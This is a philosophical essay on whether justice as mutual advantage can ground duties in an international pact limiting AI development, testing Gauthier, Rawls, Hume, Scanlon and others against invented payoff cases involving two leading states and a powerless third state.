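Inspection, sanctions and the threat of sabotage give a government incentives to comply with a pact, but they stop working if it finds a way round them. The duty to comply comes from the promise itself. If the satellites China used for inspection failed, the United States would have less incentive to observe a treaty limit but would still have a duty to observe it. China could end that duty by releasing the United States from the limit.

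Verification also affects how strong a government's sense of duty must be for it to keep the pact. With no risk of disaster and a 40 per cent chance of detection, a breach is worth 2.2 and keeping the pact is worth 2. A government that cared even slightly about keeping its word would forgo the extra 0.2. If the prize were 30 and the chance of detection stayed the same, a breach would be worth 18.4, and few governments would give that up out of honesty alone.

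If a treaty requires a party to admit inspectors, turning them away is itself a breach that the party cannot hide. A state with something to conceal must then either let the inspectors find it or openly break its word.

The threat of attack in MIRI's draft adds nothing to any state's obligations and could even undermine them. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a country that stayed outside and built superintelligence would not be breaking a promise to the coalition, however dangerous its project. The threat would give that country a strong incentive to stop or to join. But if it joined because the coalition had unlawfully threatened it with force, its consent would be void under article 52, and it would have no treaty obligation to comply even though it still had a strong incentive to.

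## Is mutual advantage a basis for justice?

A state that never joins an AI pact has no duties under it. The members may also have no duties to that state, even though it will suffer if something they build goes wrong.

Suppose that A and B, the two states that lead in AI, agree on how far each may develop it. C is a poor country with no advanced AI, no chip industry and no minerals that the others need, but any disaster would harm it too. The table gives invented payoffs, compared with a world in which nobody builds advanced AI.

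| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Loose limits | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Strict limits | 4 | 4 | −1 |

Compared with loose limits, strict limits would leave A and B each worse off by 1 and C better off by 4. But C has nothing to offer in return, so A and B settle on loose limits. If the rules of justice are those that leave every party better off than having no rules, this pact is just, and even C does better than it would without a pact. Many philosophers would still call the pact unjust to C, and a pact of this kind may not be fair between A and B either.

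### Terms that follow power

John Rawls objected that bargainers who know their own strength will agree on terms that reflect what each can do to the other. He described the result as "to each according to his threat advantage" and denied that this is a conception of justice.

Suppose loose limits give A and B 10 units in total, which they can divide in any proportion by allowing one to go further than the other. Without a pact each gets 1, so the pact gains them 8 units. Gauthier's bargaining rule splits the gain evenly in a case like this, and each ends up with 5. But suppose A could sabotage B's data centres, which would make A lose 1 unit and B lose 4. If they bargain under that threat, A starts from 0 and B from −3. The gain to be split is now 13 units, so A ends up with 6.5 and B with 3.5, and A is 1.5 better off without having carried out the threat.

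Brian Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) contrasts justice as mutual advantage with justice as impartiality, under which fair terms do not depend on anyone's bargaining power. Rawls thought that terms based on power would be unstable. His *Political Liberalism* (1993) uses a treaty between two hostile states as its model of a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side observes only while the balance of forces makes it worthwhile. If the weaker state catches up with the stronger one, it will want to renegotiate.

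Gauthier replied with the Lockean proviso, which bars A from improving its terms by threatening sabotage. He also argued that a threat is not credible if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A would lose 1 by attacking, so B can expect A not to attack, and bargaining should start from 1 each.

This works against bluffs, but A might gain from the attack itself, because it would slow a rival. B then has good reason to believe the threat. B could refuse to bargain from an unfair starting point, but A could just as firmly refuse to bargain from any other. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) quotes Vanderschraaf's complaint that the baseline contains "too much of the moral structure" that Gauthier hoped to derive from the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that even if nobody had ever dominated anyone, unequal talents could still lead to domination.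 Similarly, A might be ahead only because it has more engineers and cheaper electricity, which the proviso lets it use. The proviso is a reasonable account of where fair bargaining should start, but Gauthier does not show that a stronger, self-interested state would accept it.

The proviso protects C even less. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier considers someone who dumps waste in a river and kills the fish downstream. This leaves the people there worse off, but he doesn't profit from their loss, since he would dump the waste even if nobody lived there. Gauthier thinks the proviso forbids this only if the two sides want to cooperate. A and B endanger C in the same way, since they would build the same systems if C did not exist and they want nothing from C.

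### States with nothing to offer

The exclusion objection begins from an argument that a defender of mutual advantage seems bound to accept.

1. Justice requires of each party only what benefits it, given that the others do their part.
2. A and B benefit from protecting C only if C can contribute something or can harm them if they refuse.
3. C can do neither.
4. A and B therefore owe C nothing as a matter of justice.

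Critics think the conclusion is plainly false and reject the first premise, but Gauthier accepted a similar conclusion. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, quotes Gauthier's statement that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality." Gauthier told readers whose intuitions conflicted with this to ask what weight intuitions could have if morality is part of rational choice.

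Hume had reached a similar view in his *Enquiries*. He imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak ever to make us feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no property. He added that Europeans had been tempted to think of the native peoples of America in this way, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His example shows the danger of letting the strong decide who is too weak to be owed justice.

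Allen Buchanan argued in *The Morality of Inclusion* (1993) that who can contribute depends partly on which scheme of cooperation people have chosen. Someone who cannot walk is much less disadvantaged in a town with ramps than in one with stairs. If A and B refuse to sell advanced chips to C, they help to make C weak and then treat its weakness as a reason to ignore it. Eva Kittay pointed out that a contract is also likely to neglect those who care for dependent people. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum extended the objection to poor countries, which are far from equal to the rich countries they bargain with.

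C is an extreme case. The Netherlands and Taiwan, for example, make equipment and chips that the leading developers need, so they have something to bargain with. A small state might also supply inspectors whom both rivals trust. But the rivals need only a few such states, and if only those states had a claim to safety, most countries would be unprotected.

#### Insurance

Lawrence Becker replied in 2005 that many disabled people can contribute if others accommodate them. He thought a mutually advantageous insurance scheme could provide for those who can't. A healthy person may become disabled, just as a leading state may fall behind, so each has some reason to insure against this.

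Suppose ten leading states each have a 10 per cent chance of falling behind, and a scheme pays 20 to any that does. The expected total cost is 20, or 2 for each state. If the scheme also covers C, which has already fallen behind and cannot pay a premium, the expected total is 40 and each of the ten pays 4. A self-interested state among the ten would choose the cheaper scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Becker needs everyone to agree to equal premiums before they know their own condition, and that it is hard to see why self-interested people who already know it would do so. Insurance therefore gives A and B a reason to protect states that may fall behind later, but not to protect C.

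#### Protection through someone else's agreement

Andrew Cohen suggested that those who cannot bargain might gain moral standing from the agreements of those who can. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob will make a contract with Jane only if she grants moral standing to his dog, Rosko. If she later hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob. Similarly, if many of B's citizens had relatives in C, B might sign only if A accepted that endangering C would wrong C.

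Julia Tanner replied that this standing depends on what the bargainers happen to care about. B might insist on protecting C but not C's neighbour, or drop the demand when it required large concessions. Eriksson makes a related point about disabled children, whose parents may protect them but will probably die first.

Cohen's proposal gives C a real claim only if B cannot release A from the duty. Otherwise, C has only a favour from B. Under articles 36 and 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two states can give a third state a right, and they cannot revoke it without that state's consent if they intended it to be irrevocable. C could therefore hold a right without offering anything in return. But A and B would first have to want to give C that right, and mutual advantage alone does not explain why they would.

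#### Vanderschraaf's game

In *Strategic Justice* (2019), Vanderschraaf tried to show that self-interested people can have reason to share with those who cannot retaliate. In his game, people meet in changing pairs over many rounds, with no fixed last round. In each pair, a provider produces a good and decides how much to offer the recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the good, leaving both with nothing. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider could safely keep the whole good if nobody else reacted. Roles change at random, so a provider in one round may be an inactive recipient in a later one.

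Vanderschraaf's players follow these rules:

- A provider offers half to an innocent recipient and nothing to a guilty one.
- An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects any offer from a guilty one, however generous.
- A provider who offers an innocent recipient less than half becomes guilty.

A provider who gives an inactive recipient nothing is therefore worse off later, because other providers give him nothing and active recipients destroy what he produces. If everyone is inactive often enough, they all do better under these rules than if providers shared only with active recipients.

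Eriksson reports that equal sharing benefits even a provider who has the bad luck to meet only inactive recipients, as long as she is inactive herself more than 29.29 per cent of the time. One way to get this figure is to assume that she is always either a provider or inactive, and that a share's value is the square root of its size. The whole good is then worth 1 and half of it about 0.71, so she loses 0.29 each time she provides and gains 0.71 each time she is inactive. If she is inactive for a proportion *x* of the time, she benefits overall when 0.71*x* is greater than 0.29(1 − *x*), so *x* must be above 0.29.

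Leading states might follow rules like these if each expected to be helpless at times. But a state that thinks it is about to gain a decisive advantage does not expect to be helpless again, so it lacks this reason to follow them.

Eriksson objects that contributors could do better still by sharing with everyone except those who will never be providers, since fewer people would then divide the same amount of the good. Vanderschraaf's rules would punish anyone who did this, but self-interested contributors have no reason to adopt such rules. The objection holds only if contributors can tell who will never contribute, which is usually easy, as it would be for A and B to identify C.

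Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes three charges against such a system: that it cannot protect the vulnerable, that it may not, and that it probably will not. Vanderschraaf's game answers the first. Van Schoelandt concedes that no defender of mutual advantage can guarantee protection, and suggests that this may be too much to ask of a conception of justice. That is a fair reply to someone who wants certainty, but C's complaint is that A and B will probably ignore it.

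#### Humanity instead of justice

Sugden gives a simpler version of the story. Workers in some British communities used to hold a collection for anyone who fell sick. Each had reason to give, because those who did not could not expect help when they fell sick themselves. Suppose the workers also decide to help members who can never afford to give. If there are only a few such members, everyone can still have reason to follow this rule once it exists. Sugden denies that the rule is mutually advantageous between those who can give and those who cannot, because two people would never have agreed to help each other if one of them was unable to. He thinks people extend the rule out of humanity, and sees no need to call the duty one of justice.

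He also points out that humanity can create serious obligations. Hume thought a father had a duty to care for his children, although he did not count it as a duty of justice. But Hume's powerless creatures had no rights, however gently people treated them. If A and B owe C only humanity, they might give it generous aid, but C would have no standing to claim it. C wants the stronger position of being able to object when A and B put its people at risk.

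Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) offers a middle way, a social contract with two levels. People who share moral ideals settle their conflicts by those ideals, while those without shared ideals fall back on a minimal morality that each side can accept as a means to lasting peace. This minimal morality lets the parties bargain according to their power, provided that, if there is enough to go round, each can meet its basic needs. Van Schoelandt thinks the two levels are a simplification and that there is a continuum between them.

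Moehler's theory suits an AI pact between rivals quite well. A and B need not agree about justice to see that a race could ruin them both. Citizens of A and C may also share ideals that condemn endangering C's citizens. Such ideals would give C a complaint that does not depend on its bargaining power, but accepting that complaint means giving up the claim that mutual advantage is the whole of justice. If no such ideals connect C to A or B, the theory's minimal level may offer C little, because A and B do not need C's cooperation to live in peace.

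### A mistake or a wrong?

Suppose A secretly builds a system above the agreed limit, and an accident with it kills people in B and C. On Gauthier's theory, A's leaders were irrational, because they departed from a way of deliberating that served A's own interests. Nicholas Southwood objects that they would have reason to be angry with themselves but not to feel guilty. Carlsmith similarly complains that the victims' suffering matters in Gauthier's explanation only because they would have bargained against it, and A needs its bargaining partners. The explanation is even less adequate for C, which would not have taken part in the bargaining.

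Gauthier's best answer is his portrait of the "liberal individual" in the last chapter of *Morals by Agreement*. He thought people who live under fair terms come to value their partners and the things they can do together. Someone may join an orchestra to improve her own playing and end up caring whether the others play well. If she then lets them down, she can feel guilty on their account.

This is a plausible account of how many people come to care about each other. Officials who work for years with a rival's inspectors might well come to care about them in the same way. But the account explains why the officials would feel guilty, while Southwood asked whether they would have reason to feel guilty. Working with B also wouldn't teach A's officials to care about C.

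Carlsmith grants that any theory that derives reasons from a person's own aims can answer someone who cares for nobody only by appealing to that person's aims. Gauthier at least tries to give such a person an answer. The objection therefore counts against his theory as an explanation of why killing people in another country is wrong, but it does not refute the theory as advice to a self-interested government.

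### Valuing a partner only for the gains

Jean Hampton argued that basing cooperation on self-interest faces a dilemma. If greed and fear cause conflict in the state of nature, people will still be greedy and afraid after they make a contract. If they fight because each reasons that it is better to break agreements, they will reason the same way about the contract. In either case they will break it. She also thought that people who valued each other only for what they gain from cooperating would probably never solve the compliance problem, and that they would need some natural inclination towards morality.

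The best reply is that an agreement can change the parties' situation without changing their characters. If A and B race because neither can see what the other is doing, inspectors can remove that cause even if both governments stay as selfish as before. The Montreal Protocol worked well without requiring governments to value one another. Gauthier would also say that the parties can change how they deliberate, though he then has to show that acting on the new disposition is rational.

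Hampton's argument is strongest where inspections fail. If A could cheat safely and gain a great deal, and its government saw B only as a source of benefits, that government would have no reason left not to cheat. But Hampton did not think that people should sacrifice themselves for others without limit. She agreed with Gauthier that moral and political rules should serve each person's interests, so that they are not used to exploit people.

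### Assurance and convention

If mutual advantage cannot explain why a breach wrongs B, the duty may come from the promise itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the view that promisors bind themselves by their own power with views that rely on a convention or on the expectations they create. T. M. Scanlon appeals to expectations. His Principle F, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), applies to A's promise if these conditions hold:

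1. A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will observe the limits unless B agrees otherwise.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
3. A acts in order to give B that assurance, and has good reason to believe that it has done so.
4. B knows all this, and A intends B to know it and knows that B does.

A must then observe the limits, unless B releases it or it has a special justification. Scanlon argues that nobody could reasonably reject this principle. People have good reason to want assurances they can rely on, and anyone who does not want the burden can decline to give one.

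The principle applies whether or not A gains by complying, and even if B lost nothing by relying on A. Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) describe Scanlon's example of a man with an embarrassing secret, who asks someone who knows it to promise not to tell. The man would have acted the same way without the promise, but telling would still wrong him. Similarly, A's secret breach could wrong B even if B would have limited its own AI out of fear anyway.

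However, rivals who distrust each other may find it hard to satisfy the principle. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace argued that Scanlon's account is circular. B is assured by A's promise only if B thinks the promise gives A a reason to comply, but on Scanlon's account that reason depends on B already being assured. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against this charge, but thinks Scanlon's theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. A government with a long record of deceit might be in that position, because nobody believes it. Yet it would be strange if a state could escape its duties by being known as a liar. Inspectors might make B confident that A will comply, but B would then be relying on the inspectors at least as much as on A's word.

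Hume traces the duty to keep one's word to the convention that his two farmers lacked. People first adopt this convention out of self-interest. In a large society the loss from breaking one's word is more remote, and people may be tempted to ignore it. But bystanders sympathise with the victims, so they come to disapprove of breaches even when they lose nothing themselves. According to the notes from Pomona College, education and "the artifices of politicians" strengthen this feeling. For Hume, saying that someone has an obligation means that people disapprove in this way when he fails to meet it.

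Sugden adds that people resent it when others deliberately frustrate their expectations. If A keeps the limits and has come to expect the same of B, A will resent B's cheating, and so will others who keep such agreements. Governments already make treaties and condemn those who break them, so a new AI pact would not have to wait for a moral convention to develop from nothing.

Hume's account has difficulty with promises made outside any shared practice of promising. Liberman (2020) recalls Scanlon's story of two strangers from different societies whose hunting weapons have landed on opposite sides of a river. They promise each other an exchange, though they share no convention of promising. If one throws back the other's weapon and gets nothing in return, he seems to have a complaint, which Scanlon can explain better than Hume. But Hume can more easily explain why people can condemn a distrusted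 government for breaking a promise that nobody expected it to keep.

### Promises made from fear

Hume compared a badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon with someone who promises money to a robber. Both promise out of fear, but we think only the surgeon is entitled to the money. Hume explained this by arguing that our feelings about promises follow the public interest. People would suffer if surgeons could not rely on their patients' promises to pay, or if robbers could rely on such promises from their victims.

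A pact that A and B sign because both fear losing control of AI is like the promise to the surgeon, since neither state created the other's fear in order to extract a promise. Scanlon's principle can also apply, because A can act voluntarily while afraid, and B's fear makes A's assurance more valuable to B. If the danger later shrinks, A may lose its motive for signing, but B can still hold A to its word.

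If A got B to sign by threatening to sabotage B's data centres, B's promise would be more like the one to the robber. *Promising Under Duress* (Saprai, 2019) reports the dominant view that coerced promises give the coercer no right to performance and the victim no new reason to perform. Seana Shiffrin agrees that the coercer gains no right, but thinks the victim may gain a reason if he offered the promise himself instead of repeating what the coercer dictated, so B might have some reason to keep terms it had proposed under threat. Hobbes would have held B to its promise, as he held the freed prisoner to his ransom.

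C's consent played no part in the pact between A and B, but they could still publicly assure C that they would not exceed the limits. If C wanted that assurance and had reason to believe it, Scanlon's principle would give C a claim even though C had offered nothing in exchange. Hume could allow for such a claim if the practice of promising covered assurances to the weak and people condemned those who broke them.

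Even without an assurance, C can object to the risk itself. Under loose limits, A and B each gain 1 by imposing a further loss of 4 on C. On Scanlon's wider theory, C could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this.
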